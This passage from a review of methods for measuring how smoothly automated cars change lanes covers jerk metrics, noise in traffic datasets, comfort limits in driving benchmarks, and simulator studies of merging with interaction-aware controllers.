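| Mean squared jerk (m²/s⁶) | 138 | 2.2 | 0.19 | 7.5 |
| Log dimensionless jerk | −5.3 | −5.3 | −5.3 | −8.6 |
| Spectral arc length | −1.4 | −1.4 | −1.4 | −3.1 |
| Cumulative heading change (radians) | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Average angle to the lane (radians) | 0.070 | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

Only log dimensionless jerk and spectral arc length give the three smooth lane changes the same score and the hesitant one a worse score.

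### Topological complexity

To calculate topological complexity, researchers can picture each road user's path as a strand running through time and study how the strands wind around one another, like those of a braid. Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation*, describe such methods as ways to sort the joint behaviour of several people or robots into distinct classes. For two cars, a simpler quantity of the same kind is the winding number:

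winding number = (total change in direction of the line from one car to the other) ÷ 2π

The winding number is measured in turns. When one car overtakes another, each holding a steady speed in its own lane, the line between them swings from pointing ahead to pointing behind. The winding number is therefore about one half, even though neither car has turned, braked or accelerated. A car weaving on an empty road has no winding number, because there is no second car.

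Topological complexity is also the same whichever car the calculation starts from, so it cannot show which car moved smoothly. Scarì and colleagues note that low complexity often goes with smoother trajectories. That may be true, since drivers who meet fewer vehicles have fewer reasons to adjust their course. An analyst could therefore use topological complexity to check whether two cars faced equally difficult traffic before comparing their smoothness.

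### Which measures match human judgment

Smoothness measures have been used longest in medicine, where researchers use them to track recovery after a stroke. Balasubramanian and colleagues report that smoothness correlates with the Fugl-Meyer assessment, a standard clinical score of impaired movement. This supports using smoothness as a sign of recovery, but the assessment does not rate how smooth a movement looks. They prefer log dimensionless jerk and spectral arc length mainly for mathematical reasons, based on simulated movements in which adding or lengthening interruptions should always worsen the score.

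Other measures have worked less well with patients. According to *Assessment of movement quality in robot-assisted upper limb rehabilitation after stroke*, the ratio of average to peak acceleration correlated only weakly with clinical scores. In a study described in *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*, several measures showed patients moving more smoothly as they recovered, but average jerk divided by peak speed seemed to show the opposite. In a master's thesis, Scheltinga counted 31 smoothness measures in stroke research and found that some were invalid because they depended on duration or speed.

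*Characterizing Movement Fluency in Musical Performance* describes smoothness as very noticeable, but says it is difficult to find a measure that allows comparisons between people and tasks.

The most direct comparison with human ratings comes from Trepella and colleagues' robot tests. Thirty people took part in 320 runs, in which a robot used eight steering methods in eight situations. They rated the robot's naturalness, which the survey defined as the smoothness of its trajectory, from 1 to 5. When the robot passed someone in a corridor, the method with the most cumulative heading change (4.93 radians) had the lowest average rating (1.6). But another method turned the robot almost as much (4.81 radians) and was rated 2.6.

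When two people crossed the robot's path, the method with the lowest rating, 1.3, had only 3.37 radians of heading change, a quarter of the highest value. That method made the robot stutter, and stopping and starting in a straight line adds no heading change. Trepella and colleagues found a link between heading change and naturalness only in individual cases. Each combination had five runs, so most differences in the ratings were too uncertain to be more than tendencies.

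Stratton and colleagues had 80 people assemble towers of blocks while a robot moved around them, at one site in Michigan and one in Toulouse. They used average acceleration to detect sudden changes of speed. Average acceleration was lower when the robot predicted people's movements with a trained neural network than when it assumed they would keep a constant velocity, and one participant called its driving with the network "a lot smoother". Yet participants reported similar discomfort with the two methods. In Toulouse, they reported more discomfort when the robot moved faster and more directly, so less irregular paths went with less comfort. The Toulouse room was cramped, and a robot taking a direct path may have left people less space. Stratton and colleagues say the connection between such measures and people's impressions is still under investigation.

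Wang and colleagues proposed mean squared jerk as a measure of naturalness without asking people how natural the robots looked. Biswas and colleagues did not collect ratings either, and path irregularity barely distinguished the four steering methods they simulated. The averages ranged from 1.56 to 1.68 radians, even though the methods succeeded in anywhere from 9 to 32 of 33 runs. The averages also look too high. An average of 1.68 radians would mean a robot usually pointed slightly away from its goal, yet the paths of the method with that score were only about 4% longer than a straight line.

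None of these researchers compared a smoothness score with drivers' opinions of another car. Log dimensionless jerk and spectral arc length are the best-supported measures of shape, but the evidence comes from studies of arm movements. Researchers have done some testing of cumulative heading change and path irregularity with people near robots, with mixed results.

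## Measuring smoothness from recordings of traffic

Every smoothness score for a lane change starts from a record of the car's position over time. Recording the position does not disturb drivers, and those who are unaware of it drive as they normally would. Other methods reflect what a driver feels more closely, but most of them interfere with driving.

### Sensors, buttons and questions

| Method | What it captures | How it disturbs driving |
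|---|---|---|
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Electrical activity of the brain | Electrodes on the scalp; head and jaw movements spoil the signal |
| Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) | Blood oxygen near the brain's surface | A headset, and a period of rest before the drive |
| Heart rate | Arousal and physical effort | A chest strap or wristband |
| Skin conductance | Sweating, which rises with arousal | Electrodes, often on the hand that steers |
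| Eye tracking | Where the driver looks, and for how long | Special glasses or a camera, and a calibration |
| Rating buttons | The driver's own judgment at each moment | A second task during the drive |
| Freezing a simulator to ask questions | What the driver has noticed and expects | Stops the drive; impossible on a real road |

Body sensors detect a reaction but not its cause. A driver's heart may beat faster from fear, anger or the effort of steering. Of the methods in the table, only buttons and questions let people report their comfort directly. Scarì and colleagues used both buttons and eye tracking in their merging experiment.

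Brain sensors often depend on people's own judgments too. In *Safety Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles Integrating Passenger Physiological States by fNIRS* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), ten people wore an fNIRS headset and watched a simulated car deal with sudden braking ahead, a car cutting in and a pedestrian crossing. They rested for 20 seconds for a baseline, then pressed a key whenever they felt at risk. A program learned to recognise those moments from four-second windows of brain data. Because it learned from the key presses, it could at best reproduce the participants' own reports of risk.

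Zhang and colleagues call fNIRS non-invasive, but a driver would still have to wear the headset. They list outside light, shifting sensors, heartbeat and blood pressure as sources of interference. Their participants did not have to drive, and they reported risk rather than comfort.

### Where the recordings come from

An automated car's own log is usually the best record of its motion, because the car's sensors measure acceleration directly. But according to *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the recording car's logged trajectory in the public dataset Argoverse 2 is sometimes physically implausible, mainly because its speed estimates are unstable at the beginning or end of a recording. Researchers without access to a car's log can put a satellite receiver in the car. *Benchmarking Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* (2025)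 used one that recorded ten positions a second.

An automated car also tracks the vehicles around it with cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains such tracks in 9.1-second segments, with a reading every tenth of a second. Each segment is long enough to cover most lane changes, but little of the driving before and after. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction* found fewer physically impossible tracks of other road users in Waymo's data than in the two Argoverse datasets.

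Timing can also be wrong. In Argoverse 1, about 23% of trajectories did not keep to the nominal ten readings a second, and some labelled as 5 seconds long lasted anywhere from 4.8 to 25.6 seconds. If an analyst treated the longest of these as a 5-second recording with evenly spaced readings, its jerk would come out about 135 times too high, because calculating jerk from positions involves dividing by the cube of the time step.

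Roadside cameras record every vehicle that passes, but only over a short distance. In *Motion Planning for Connected Automated Vehicles at Occluded Intersections With Infrastructure Sensors*, Müller, Strohbeck and colleagues (2021) used cameras and lidar that covered about 85 metres from a junction in Ulm. A car at 90 km/h would cross that distance in 3.4 seconds, less time than many lane changes take.

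Drones can film traffic from directly above, so vehicles rarely hide one another. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) uses an aerial dataset of 1,041 vehicles on an expressway in Nanjing, with 24 readings a second. Speeds recalculated from the positions differed from the stored speeds by about 0.05 m/s, and recalculated accelerations differed from the stored ones by 0.13 m/s², about a quarter of the median acceleration. The stored accelerations were smoother, which suggests that someone had already filtered the data. The dataset is fairly consistent with itself, but these comparisons do not measure its position error. That would require an independent record, such as precise satellite positions from a test car.

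A phone's accelerometer can record many readings a second at almost no cost, but only for the car it is in, and someone has to agree to carry the phone. The accelerometer also registers gravity, so tipping the phone by one degree produces a false acceleration of 0.17 m/s².

### How small position errors become large jerk errors

The simplest way to calculate jerk is to take four successive positions, x₁ to x₄, separated by a time step Δt:

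jerk ≈ (x₄ − 3x₃ + 3x₂ − x₁) ÷ Δt³

Each position contains some error. If the errors are independent, their squares add up in proportion to the squares of the multipliers, and 1 + 9 + 9 + 1 = 20. This gives:

typical jerk error = √20 × typical position error ÷ Δt³

Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting (2008), in *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data*, derive the corresponding formulas for speed and acceleration. With a position error of 1 centimetre, the three formulas give:

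| | 10 readings a second | 25 readings a second |
|---|---|---|
| Speed error | 0.07 m/s | 0.18 m/s |
| Acceleration error | 2.4 m/s² | 15 m/s² |
| Jerk error | 45 m/s³ | 700 m/s³ |

The peak jerk of the smooth four-second lane change is 3.3 m/s³, so at ten readings a second the error is about 14 times that peak. A faster camera makes the raw result worse because the car moves less between readings but the error in each position stays the same.

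One centimetre is also optimistic for video. Coifman and Li (2024) write in *Partial trajectory method to align and validate successive video cameras* that researchers studying speed and acceleration need positions accurate to within a few inches, and they call even that challenging. At ten readings a second, independent errors of 5 centimetres would give a jerk error of about 220 m/s³. But in practice, errors in neighbouring frames are often similar and partly cancel. If the software always places a car 5 centimetres too far back, the calculated jerk does not change.

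### What smoothing removes

Analysts reduce this error by filtering the data. The simplest filter, a moving average, replaces each position with the average of the positions around it. A longer averaging period, or window, removes more of the error but also more of the car's real motion. The table shows how a moving average would change the peak sideways jerk of the four lane changes from the previous section, in m/s³. The last row gives the typical jerk error from independent position errors of 1 centimetre at ten readings a second.

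| | No filter | 1-second window | 2-second window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, 2 s | 26.3 | 9.8 | 2.5 |
| Smooth, 4 s | 3.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Smooth, 6 s | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Hesitant, 6 s | 6.7 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Typical error | 45 | 3.5 | 1.7 |

Even with a two-second window, the error is larger than the peak jerk of every lane change except the fastest. The filter also reduces the difference between fast and slow lane changes. Without a filter, the peak jerk of the two-second lane change is 27 times that of the six-second one, but with the longer window it is only 6 times as large.

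Long windows can hide hesitation as well. With a two-second window, the hesitant car seems to keep moving sideways over the lane marking at about 0.1 metres per second instead of stopping there. The same filter completely removes weaving that repeats every two seconds.

Other filters lose less of the real motion for the same reduction in error. A Savitzky-Golay filter fits a short curve to the readings in each window and takes the curve's value or slope at the middle of the window. Fitting a cubic curve to 11 readings, which span one second, would reduce the jerk error in the example to about 0.8 m/s³. But this filter also blurs any change in jerk that is much shorter than its window.

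The order of smoothing and calculating speed matters near the ends of a recording, where the smoothing window has to shrink. Thiemann and colleagues show that smoothing an accelerating car's positions first introduces a false change of speed there. When they added random errors to artificial trajectories, they recovered the original motion better by calculating speed and acceleration first and smoothing afterwards. Anyone measuring smoothness could run the same test on a lane change with a known smoothness score.

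To make their scores comparable with those of other studies, researchers should report:

- the number of readings per second and the estimated position error
- any smoothing by the publisher of the dataset
- the type of filter, its window in seconds, and whether they applied it before or after calculating jerk
- the rule for marking the start and end of each manoeuvre
- the exact formula for the score.

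Giving the results for a shorter and a longer window would also help. If the choice of window determines which of two lane changes appears smoother, the recordings are not good enough to rank them.

### Errors in the NGSIM data

The best-known example of these problems is NGSIM, a set of recordings that the US Federal Highway Administration began in the early 2000s to improve traffic simulations. In 2005, seven cameras on a tall building beside the I-80 motorway near San Francisco recorded 5,648 vehicles over about 500 metres. The data became a standard resource for studying how drivers follow one another and change lanes.

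Thiemann and colleagues found that the published accelerations seemed to have been calculated directly from unfiltered positions. In an early version, two thirds of them were at or beyond the file's limit of ±3 m/s², and one driver appeared to switch between hard acceleration and hard braking several times a second. In later versions, about 10% of accelerations were beyond 3 m/s², and the cars' speeds clustered around values about 0.7 m/s apart.

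They chose smoothing widths of 0.5 seconds for position, 1 second for speed and 4 seconds for acceleration. They kept the position width short because heavier smoothing made lane changes seem longer. The 4-second width for acceleration may suit research on traffic flow, but it would blur most of the corrections that a smoothness score should detect.

*On the assessment of vehicle trajectory data accuracy* (2011) proposed tests for such data, including a check for implausible jerk, and applied them to all the NGSIM recordings. Researchers still use similar tests. *Benchmarking Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* treats jerk beyond 15 m/s³ in either direction as an anomaly. *Interaction Dataset of Autonomous Vehicles with Traffic Lights and Signs* (2025), which draws on Waymo's recordings, also treats more than one change in the direction of jerk within a second as an anomaly. These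 rules are reasonable for finding bad data, but a car that really did jitter would break them too, so a researcher who discarded every anomaly could lose the roughest driving.

*A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset* (Coifman and Li, 2017) concludes that cleaning the published data could not correct some of the errors in it. Coifman and Li later traced part of the problem to the joins between cameras. The views of neighbouring cameras on I-80 overlapped slightly, but NGSIM's researchers had assumed that they met exactly, so a car seemed to jump forward as it passed from one view to the next. A half-metre overlap would add 5 metres per second to the car's apparent speed for a tenth of a second. A filter would spread this jump over a longer period and make it look like a real burst of speed.

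Coifman and Li tracked the vehicles again from the original video and corrected the alignment. Their version follows 23% more vehicles over a 14% longer distance.

### Comfort scores in driving benchmarks

Developers of automated driving already turn recorded or simulated motion into comfort scores. They compare their software on benchmarks, which are shared sets of traffic situations with fixed scoring rules. In its documentation, nuPlan (2023), a benchmark built on 1,300 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, gives these limits for a comfortable drive:

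| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Forward acceleration | 2.40 m/s² |
| Braking | 4.05 m/s² |
| Sideways acceleration | 4.89 m/s² |
| Jerk along the car's direction of travel | 4.13 m/s³ |
| Total jerk | 8.37 m/s³ |
| Yaw rate (how fast the car turns) | 0.95 rad/s |
| Yaw acceleration (how fast the yaw rate changes) | 1.93 rad/s² |

A drive of up to 15 seconds fails the comfort test if it breaks any limit, even for a moment. Comfort makes up 2 of the 16 points in the weighted part of the score (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023, *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*).

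These limits test for gentleness rather than smoothness. Judged on true motion before any filtering, the smooth two-second lane change would fail, with a sideways acceleration of 5.05 m/s² and a jerk of 26.3 m/s³, while the hesitant one would pass, with 1.62 m/s² and 6.7 m/s³. *NuPlan* (2021), an early proposal for the benchmark, also listed vehicle oscillation as a measure of rider comfort. That would have been closer to smoothness, but the 2023 limits do not include it.

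NuPlan's developers set the limits by examining expert drivers' driving. When Dauner and colleagues replayed the human drives, 99% passed. A drive that fails is therefore unusual for an expert, but passengers may become uncomfortable well before a drive reaches the limits, or only after it exceeds them. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) calls the overall scoring method an initial proposal, hand-tuned for nuPlan's data and simulator.

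Limits based on one group of drivers may not suit another. *Shift & Drift* (2026), a benchmark for crowded European streets, raised the limit for jerk along the direction of travel from 4.13 to 6.0 m/s³ because the original limits would have penalised reasonable driving.

NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates four seconds of driving from a single plan, uses the same seven limits. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *When the Score Becomes the Target* that only 410 of 291,504 evaluations (0.14%) failed the comfort check. No drive could fail on sideways acceleration, because the simulator always recorded it as zero.

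NAVSIM also scores the simulated car's motion rather than the plan, and the simulated controller removes much of the plan's roughness. Zhu and colleagues smoothed the plans of one driving program, removing at least 70% of the jitter in heading, but the program's average overall score changed by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

*CodeWAM* (2026) describes two comfort checks added in the second version of NAVSIM. The first applies the limits to the simulated drive joined to the car's recorded past motion, so an abrupt change where they meet can now fail. The second compares the simulated motion from two successive plans and allows root-mean-square differences of up to 0.7 m/s² in acceleration and 0.5 m/s³ in jerk. This check could catch a program that keeps changing its plan, which is closer to the hesitation that might bother a nearby driver.

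Copying limits without the original filter can make a score meaningless. Bench2Drive, a simulator benchmark, borrowed nuPlan's limits. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) found that Bench2Drive calculated jerk as if the simulator recorded 10 readings a second instead of 20, which doubled the result. Bench2Drive's filter covered 7 readings, or about a third of a second, whereas nuPlan's covers 0.8 seconds for acceleration and 1.5 seconds for jerk. Bench2Drive also compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, so the rates were about 57 times too large.

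As a result, almost any movement failed the check. A stationary car passed, and every second it stood still counted as another pass. Across eight driving programs, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the share of time the car spent stationary. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected the errors and scored comfort by distance travelled instead of time, which reduced the correlation to 0.06. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) left Bench2Drive's comfort score out of its main comparisons. It adds that the benchmark often requires hard braking or swerving, which would count as uncomfortable under limits based on ordinary driving.

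Aghajanzadeh and colleagues cite research that links people's discomfort to acceleration and jerk. This research supports measuring these quantities, but it doesn't support the specific limits used. They tested their corrected score by checking that it rated faster programs as less comfortable, as expected, and did not ask passengers. All these benchmarks concern the comfort of people inside the car, not that of nearby drivers.

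### From motion to feelings

A recording that includes a nearby car as well as the automated one can show how the nearby driver responded. But the same response can have several causes. A driver who drops back may be anxious about the car ahead, politely making room for it, or preparing to take the next exit. A driver who does nothing may be comfortable, or may be tense but have no room to move away.

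To find out whether smoothness predicts comfort, researchers have to record the motion and collect drivers' ratings in the same encounters, because more accurate positions alone would not answer the question. They then have to test whether the smoothness score predicts the ratings of other drivers on other roads, and whether it does so better than the duration of the manoeuvre or the size of the gap. Duration and gap size can be measured from the same recording with far less error than jerk.

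## The Delft experiment on merging with an automated car

Scarì and colleagues came close to running such a test. In a driving simulator, people merged with automated cars and with one another, and reported how safe they felt during each merge. But the researchers did not calculate how smoothly any of the cars moved, so the only evidence about smoothness comes from remarks by a few participants.

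### Where smoothness fits in the framework

The experiment was meant to try out Scarì and colleagues' framework, which sorts 15 aspects of an encounter into four domains. The researchers chose one measure from each domain.

| Domain | What it covers | Measure in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction effect | The driver's safety, comfort and trust | Perceived safety, reported with buttons |
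| Interaction perception | How the driver interprets the car's behaviour | A questionnaire after the drive |
| Interaction effort | The work of dealing with the car | Time spent looking at the other car |
| Interaction ability | How well the car perceives, adapts and completes its task | Collisions, and which car went first |

Scarì and colleagues list smoothness under effort, together with workload and situation awareness (a driver's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next). Smoothness is an odd fit there because it describes the car rather than the driver, as the other two do. It belongs there only if smooth motion makes a car easier to deal with, which is part of what needs testing. The researchers chose workload as their measure of effort and did not report smoothness. They also list speed and acceleration profiles under ability, as a way to assess how smoothly a car moves,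 but did not report those either.

### How the controller plans a merge

Most controllers predict where other cars will go and then keep out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, argue that this makes automated cars defensive and hard to interpret. They propose an interaction-aware controller, which also predicts how a nearby driver would respond to each action the car might take. Scarì and colleagues adapted a later version from *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* by Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018).

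Sadigh (2020) outlines the method in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*. The controller contains a model of a driver who acts to get the highest reward, where:

driver's reward = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a feature of the situation, such as the distance to another car or to the edge of the road, and each w is the weight the driver gives it. Researchers estimate the weights from recordings of people driving in a simulator. The controller then solves two linked problems:

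predicted response = the driver's actions that maximise the driver's reward, given the car's planned actions

car's plan = the car's actions that maximise the car's own reward, given the predicted response

Suppose an automated car on a slip road is level with a driver in the motorway lane. The model may predict that the driver will brake if the car pulls in ahead, because it gives more weight to the driver avoiding a collision than to keeping a preferred speed. Pulling in then scores well. A controller that treated the driver's speed as constant would calculate that there was no room, so the car would drop back.

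In this calculation, the driver responds to actions that the car has planned but not yet carried out. A real driver cannot see the plan and has to infer it from the car's motion so far. If the driver guesses wrong or responds late, the controller may need a different plan, and the car may switch from accelerating to braking. This could make the car's motion unsteady, though Scarì and colleagues did not check whether this happened in their experiment.

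In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) rebuilt the driver model from Sadigh's controller and compared its predictions with recordings of real motorway traffic. It predicted the right kind of manoeuvre only 40% of the time. In their version, the driver's reward covers keeping a preferred speed, keeping to the lane, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. None of these depends on how smoothly the other car moves, so the model cannot predict that a jerky approach will put a driver off. The automated car's own reward could still include a penalty for jerk.

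The controller can also produce pushy driving. Sadigh describes its actions as more assertive, more efficient and, in many settings, safer. In the 2016 paper, the car merges in front of a driver to make them slow down. In the 2018 paper, it inches forward at a junction to see whether it can go, or reverses to make the other driver go first. Inching forward is less smooth than waiting, but the other driver may learn more from it.

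Before the Delft experiment, there was little evidence of how people experience this controller. According to Scarì and colleagues, the 2018 paper tested it on eight people, who saw the road from above as in a simple video game. It systematically analysed only coarse outcomes, such as whether the person yielded.

### The simulated merge

Ten pairs of people took part in the Delft experiment. Their average age was about 26, and most were students or researchers at the university who already knew about automated vehicles. Each person had a steering wheel, pedals and a virtual-reality headset that tracked their eyes, and the two simulators were linked so that the pair could meet on the same road. Scarì and colleagues told participants that they would meet only each other, to keep opinions about automated cars from affecting the results and to stop people from looking for differences they would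 not notice in ordinary traffic.

The road had a single motorway lane, joined by a slip road with a merging lane. Both cars approached under cruise control while the participants only steered, so the researchers could control the speeds and positions at which the merge began. At the start of the merging lane, a sign and a sound prompted the participants to take over the pedals as well. The speed limit was 80 km/h.

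After 10 practice runs, each person drove 40 trials in random order:

- 10 on the motorway and 10 on the slip road, with the other participant
- 10 on the motorway and 10 on the slip road, with an automated car.

The participants' cars were yellow and blue, and the automated cars were green and grey. Scarì and colleagues chose different colours so that people could say afterwards which cars had behaved unusually, but did not mention the colours beforehand.

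Participants reported their perceived safety throughout each trial with two buttons on the steering wheel. The researchers used the time participants spent looking at the other car as a sign of workload, assuming that people look more at a car that takes more effort to deal with. They analysed the period from when participants took over the pedals until the merging car crossed the lane marking.

### Collisions, looking time and perceived safety

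There were 14 collisions, 3 between participants and 11 with automated cars. Scarì and colleagues report rates of 1% and 3%, based on 200 trials in each of the four conditions, and found no statistically significant difference. The rate for participants may be too low, because each meeting between two participants counted as a trial for both. There seem to have been only 200 such meetings, compared with 400 with automated cars, which would make the rates 1.5% and 2.75%. Either way, collisions were too rare to show whether the automated cars were more dangerous, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that they were equally safe.

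The researchers excluded the collisions from the rest of the analysis. In the remaining trials, the car on the motorway usually stayed ahead. Whether the other car was automated did not significantly affect the merging order when participants were on the motorway. It did when they were on the slip road (p = 0.024), where they seem to have merged ahead of the automated car less often than ahead of another participant.

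Participants also spent significantly longer looking at the automated cars, from both lanes. Scarì and colleagues conclude that drivers need more time to understand what the automated car is doing. But they compared the total time spent looking, and a longer merge gives drivers more time to look, even if they watch the other car for the same share of it. The share of each merge spent looking would have been a better comparison.

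The cars in the simulator had no mirrors, so participants had to turn their heads to check on a car beside or behind them. Some found the headset tiring and may have turned their heads less in later trials. The random order should have spread this effect fairly evenly between human and automated partners, so fatigue probably added noise to the looking times without causing the difference.

When the merging car crossed the lane marking, participants reported feeling safe less often, and unsafe more often, if the other car was automated. In their discussion, Scarì and colleagues mention this decrease only for participants on the slip road, and the paper's text gives no significance test for it. The abstract of Scarì's master's thesis, *An Evaluation of the Merging Interaction between Humans and Interaction-Aware Vehicles* (2024), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports "significant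 increases in driver workload and decreases in perceived safety". It is unclear whether "significant" also applies to the decreases.

### What participants said about the cars

In the questionnaire, 13 of the 20 participants said they had noticed differences between cars of different colours, and on average they rated the size of the differences 3.75 out of 5. One participant described "abrupt speed changes, non-predictable driving behaviour", and another wrote that the grey car "did not seem to accelerate smoothly". These comments are the experiment's most direct evidence about smoothness, but Scarì and colleagues quote them as examples and do not say how many people made similar ones.

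Participants could plausibly see such changes in speed, because merging cars are so close together. Suppose two cars are side by side, with 3.5 metres between the driver and the other car, and one is going half a metre per second faster. The direction to the other car then changes by about 0.14 radians per second (0.5 ÷ 3.5), which is more than 100 times the growth rate calculated earlier for a car 30 metres ahead. However, the driver has to be looking sideways to see it.

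Participants also described other faults. They called the automated cars aggressive and reckless, and one wrote that the green car "didn't know what he wanted to do", whether to accelerate or stop. Another recalled that the green and grey cars would slow down, skid and crash.

In the questionnaire, participants also rated how well they had understood the other participant's intentions, and the average rating was 3.5 out of 5. They did not rate each colour separately, so the ratings cannot show whether the automated cars' intentions were harder to understand.

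All 13 people who noticed a difference said they had responded to it. Five took the initiative, for instance by speeding up to get ahead, and seven became more cautious. The last reported only a slight change.

### Other explanations for the results

Scarì and colleagues suggest that participants may have felt less safe because the automated car was less predictable and less smooth, or because it seemed aggressive and reckless. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the human and automated partners differed in all of these ways at once.

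The automated car's aggressiveness fits the results at least as well as the roughness of its trajectory does. The controller can make a car assertive by design. Perceived safety fell most clearly among participants on the slip road, who also seem to have merged ahead of the automated car less often. A car that holds its position in the motorway lane while the merging lane runs out could be alarming even if its speed never changed. However, some participants said they had become more careful around the green and grey cars and let them go first, so their caution may partly explain the merging order.

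Unclear intention is harder to separate from roughness, because a car that speeds up, slows down and speeds up again gives a rough ride and also leaves the other driver unsure whether it will go first. To tell the two apart, researchers would need a car that moves roughly but signals clearly what it will do, or one that moves smoothly but signals late.

Collisions may also have affected later trials. The analysis left out the trials with collisions, but participants could still remember them and recognise the same kind of car by its colour. One participant said that when a car's colour led them to expect dangerous behaviour, they tended to overtake so that its speed changes would not affect them. A person who had crashed with a green car might therefore feel unsafe near the next green car, however smoothly it moved. Scarì and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that asking about colours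 in the questionnaire may have encouraged people to report differences.

The automated car's controller also differed somewhat from the one Sadigh and colleagues had designed. The Delft researchers replaced the original model, which treated a car as a single moving point, with a bicycle model, which represents a car by one front wheel and one rear wheel. They also changed the limits on acceleration and steering to match the simulated vehicle, and then had to retune the weights in the reward function. Different weights might have produced a car that drove more gently or waited longer. The planning software ran on a separate computer, and network delays could have made the automated cars respond late. Scarì and colleagues say their findings cannot easily be generalised to other controllers.

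The participants were also a narrow group, mostly young people from a technical university. They may judge an automated car differently from older drivers or people who know little about the technology, even without knowing that a computer is driving. The experiment produced hundreds of trials, but they came from only 20 people, and repeated trials with one person are much weaker evidence than the same number of trials with different people.

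### Calculating smoothness from the released data

Researchers may still be able to calculate the missing smoothness scores from *Data underlying the MSc. thesis* (Scarì, 2024), a collection of 8,627 files that anyone may use. It contains raw simulator and eye-tracking data from ten sessions with two participants each. The setup and number of participants match the published experiment. Raw simulator data would normally include each car's position over time, but the description of the files does not list the variables. Positions from a simulator would also be free of camera errors.

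The formulas for a lane change would need some adapting, because an automated car on the motorway stays in its lane and any roughness would be mainly in its forward speed. Dimensionless jerk divides by the square of the peak speed, which works for a lane change because sideways speed starts and ends at zero. A car travelling at 80 km/h has a peak speed of at least 22 metres per second, whether its speed varies by half a metre per second or by three. The score would then depend mostly on the size of the speed changes, so it would measure gentleness. An analyst could instead divide by the largest departure from the starting speed, or count how often the car switches between speeding up and slowing down.

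The most informative comparison might be among the trials in which two participants merged with each other. Some participants must have merged more smoothly than others, and their partners reported how safe they felt. If people felt safer after smoother merges in these trials, neither the controller nor the green and grey paint could be the reason. The analysis would also have to account for how long each merge took, how much room there was and who went first.

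Even then, cause and effect could run in either direction. A nervous driver who brakes and hesitates can make the other car's motion less smooth, because each is responding to the other. Researchers can avoid this by setting the car's motion in advance and showing every participant the same manoeuvre, but then the car no longer reacts to what the participant does.

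## Slow and fast lane changes as judged by the driver behind

Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany recorded a merging car's preset motion in a simulator and asked people to rate it from the position of the driver behind. *Please let me merge*, a doctoral thesis (Ehrhardt, 2025), presents this study and two driving-simulator experiments that followed it. People strongly preferred slow lane changes to fast ones. Because a lane change can be slower without being smoother in shape, this preference is not clear evidence that people prefer smoother lane changes.

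### Cooperation and criticality

Participants in all three studies rated how cooperative the other driver was and how critical the situation was. The criticality scale runs from 0 ("nothing noticed") through "disruptive to driving" and "dangerous" to 10 (vehicle out of control). This rating is close to a measure of perceived safety, while the cooperation rating is a judgment of the other driver's conduct.

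Neither rating measures comfort or trust. Ehrhardt expects high criticality to go with low trust, because other researchers have linked criticality to perceived risk and perceived risk to trust. But the research on trust concerns people deciding whether to use an automated vehicle themselves, so it is only an assumption that the link holds for someone driving near one.

A lane change that is rated more cooperative is not always rated less critical. Ehrhardt describes a 2018 simulator study of unforced lane changes, which drivers make by choice, for example to overtake. Kauffmann and colleagues varied how long the car indicated before moving over, how long the lane change took and when the car accelerated. Participants rated longer lane changes as more cooperative but not significantly less critical. They gave higher criticality ratings when the car accelerated late. These ratings may have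 depended on the gap to the driver behind, which shrinks when a car pulls in and only later speeds up.

### Eighteen videos of a merging car

A car on a slip road has to change lanes before the road runs out. Ehrhardt, Graeber and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the communication means of lateral driving dynamics*, made 18 videos of such merges. Each shows the view from a car travelling at 80 km/h in the right-hand lane of a German motorway, with a heavy vehicle ahead and another car joining from the right. The videos differed in three ways:

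- The lane change took 2, 4 or 6 seconds.
- It ended 0, 100 or 200 metres before the end of the merging lane.
- The merging car either had a turquoise light strip, which meant that it was driving itself, or had no strip.

The merging car sped up evenly from 50 km/h and reached 80 km/h as it completed the lane change. The viewer's car then braked to restore a safe distance. People watched each video once, without pausing, in random order on a tablet or computer. The analysis covers 68 people aged 18 to 78, with an average age of just under 30.

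| Duration of lane change | Average cooperation (1–10) | Average criticality (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 3.74 | 5.90 |
| 4 s | 5.37 | 3.80 |
| 6 s | 5.97 | 3.14 |

Every difference between durations was statistically significant. Ehrhardt gives the effect sizes as partial eta squared, which for a study like this is:

partial η² = variation due to the factor ÷ (variation due to the factor + variation in how individuals responded to it)

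It is 0 if the factor made no difference on average and 1 if it affected everyone equally.

| Factor | Cooperation | Criticality |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Position in the merging lane | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Interaction of duration and position | 0.18 | 0.21 |

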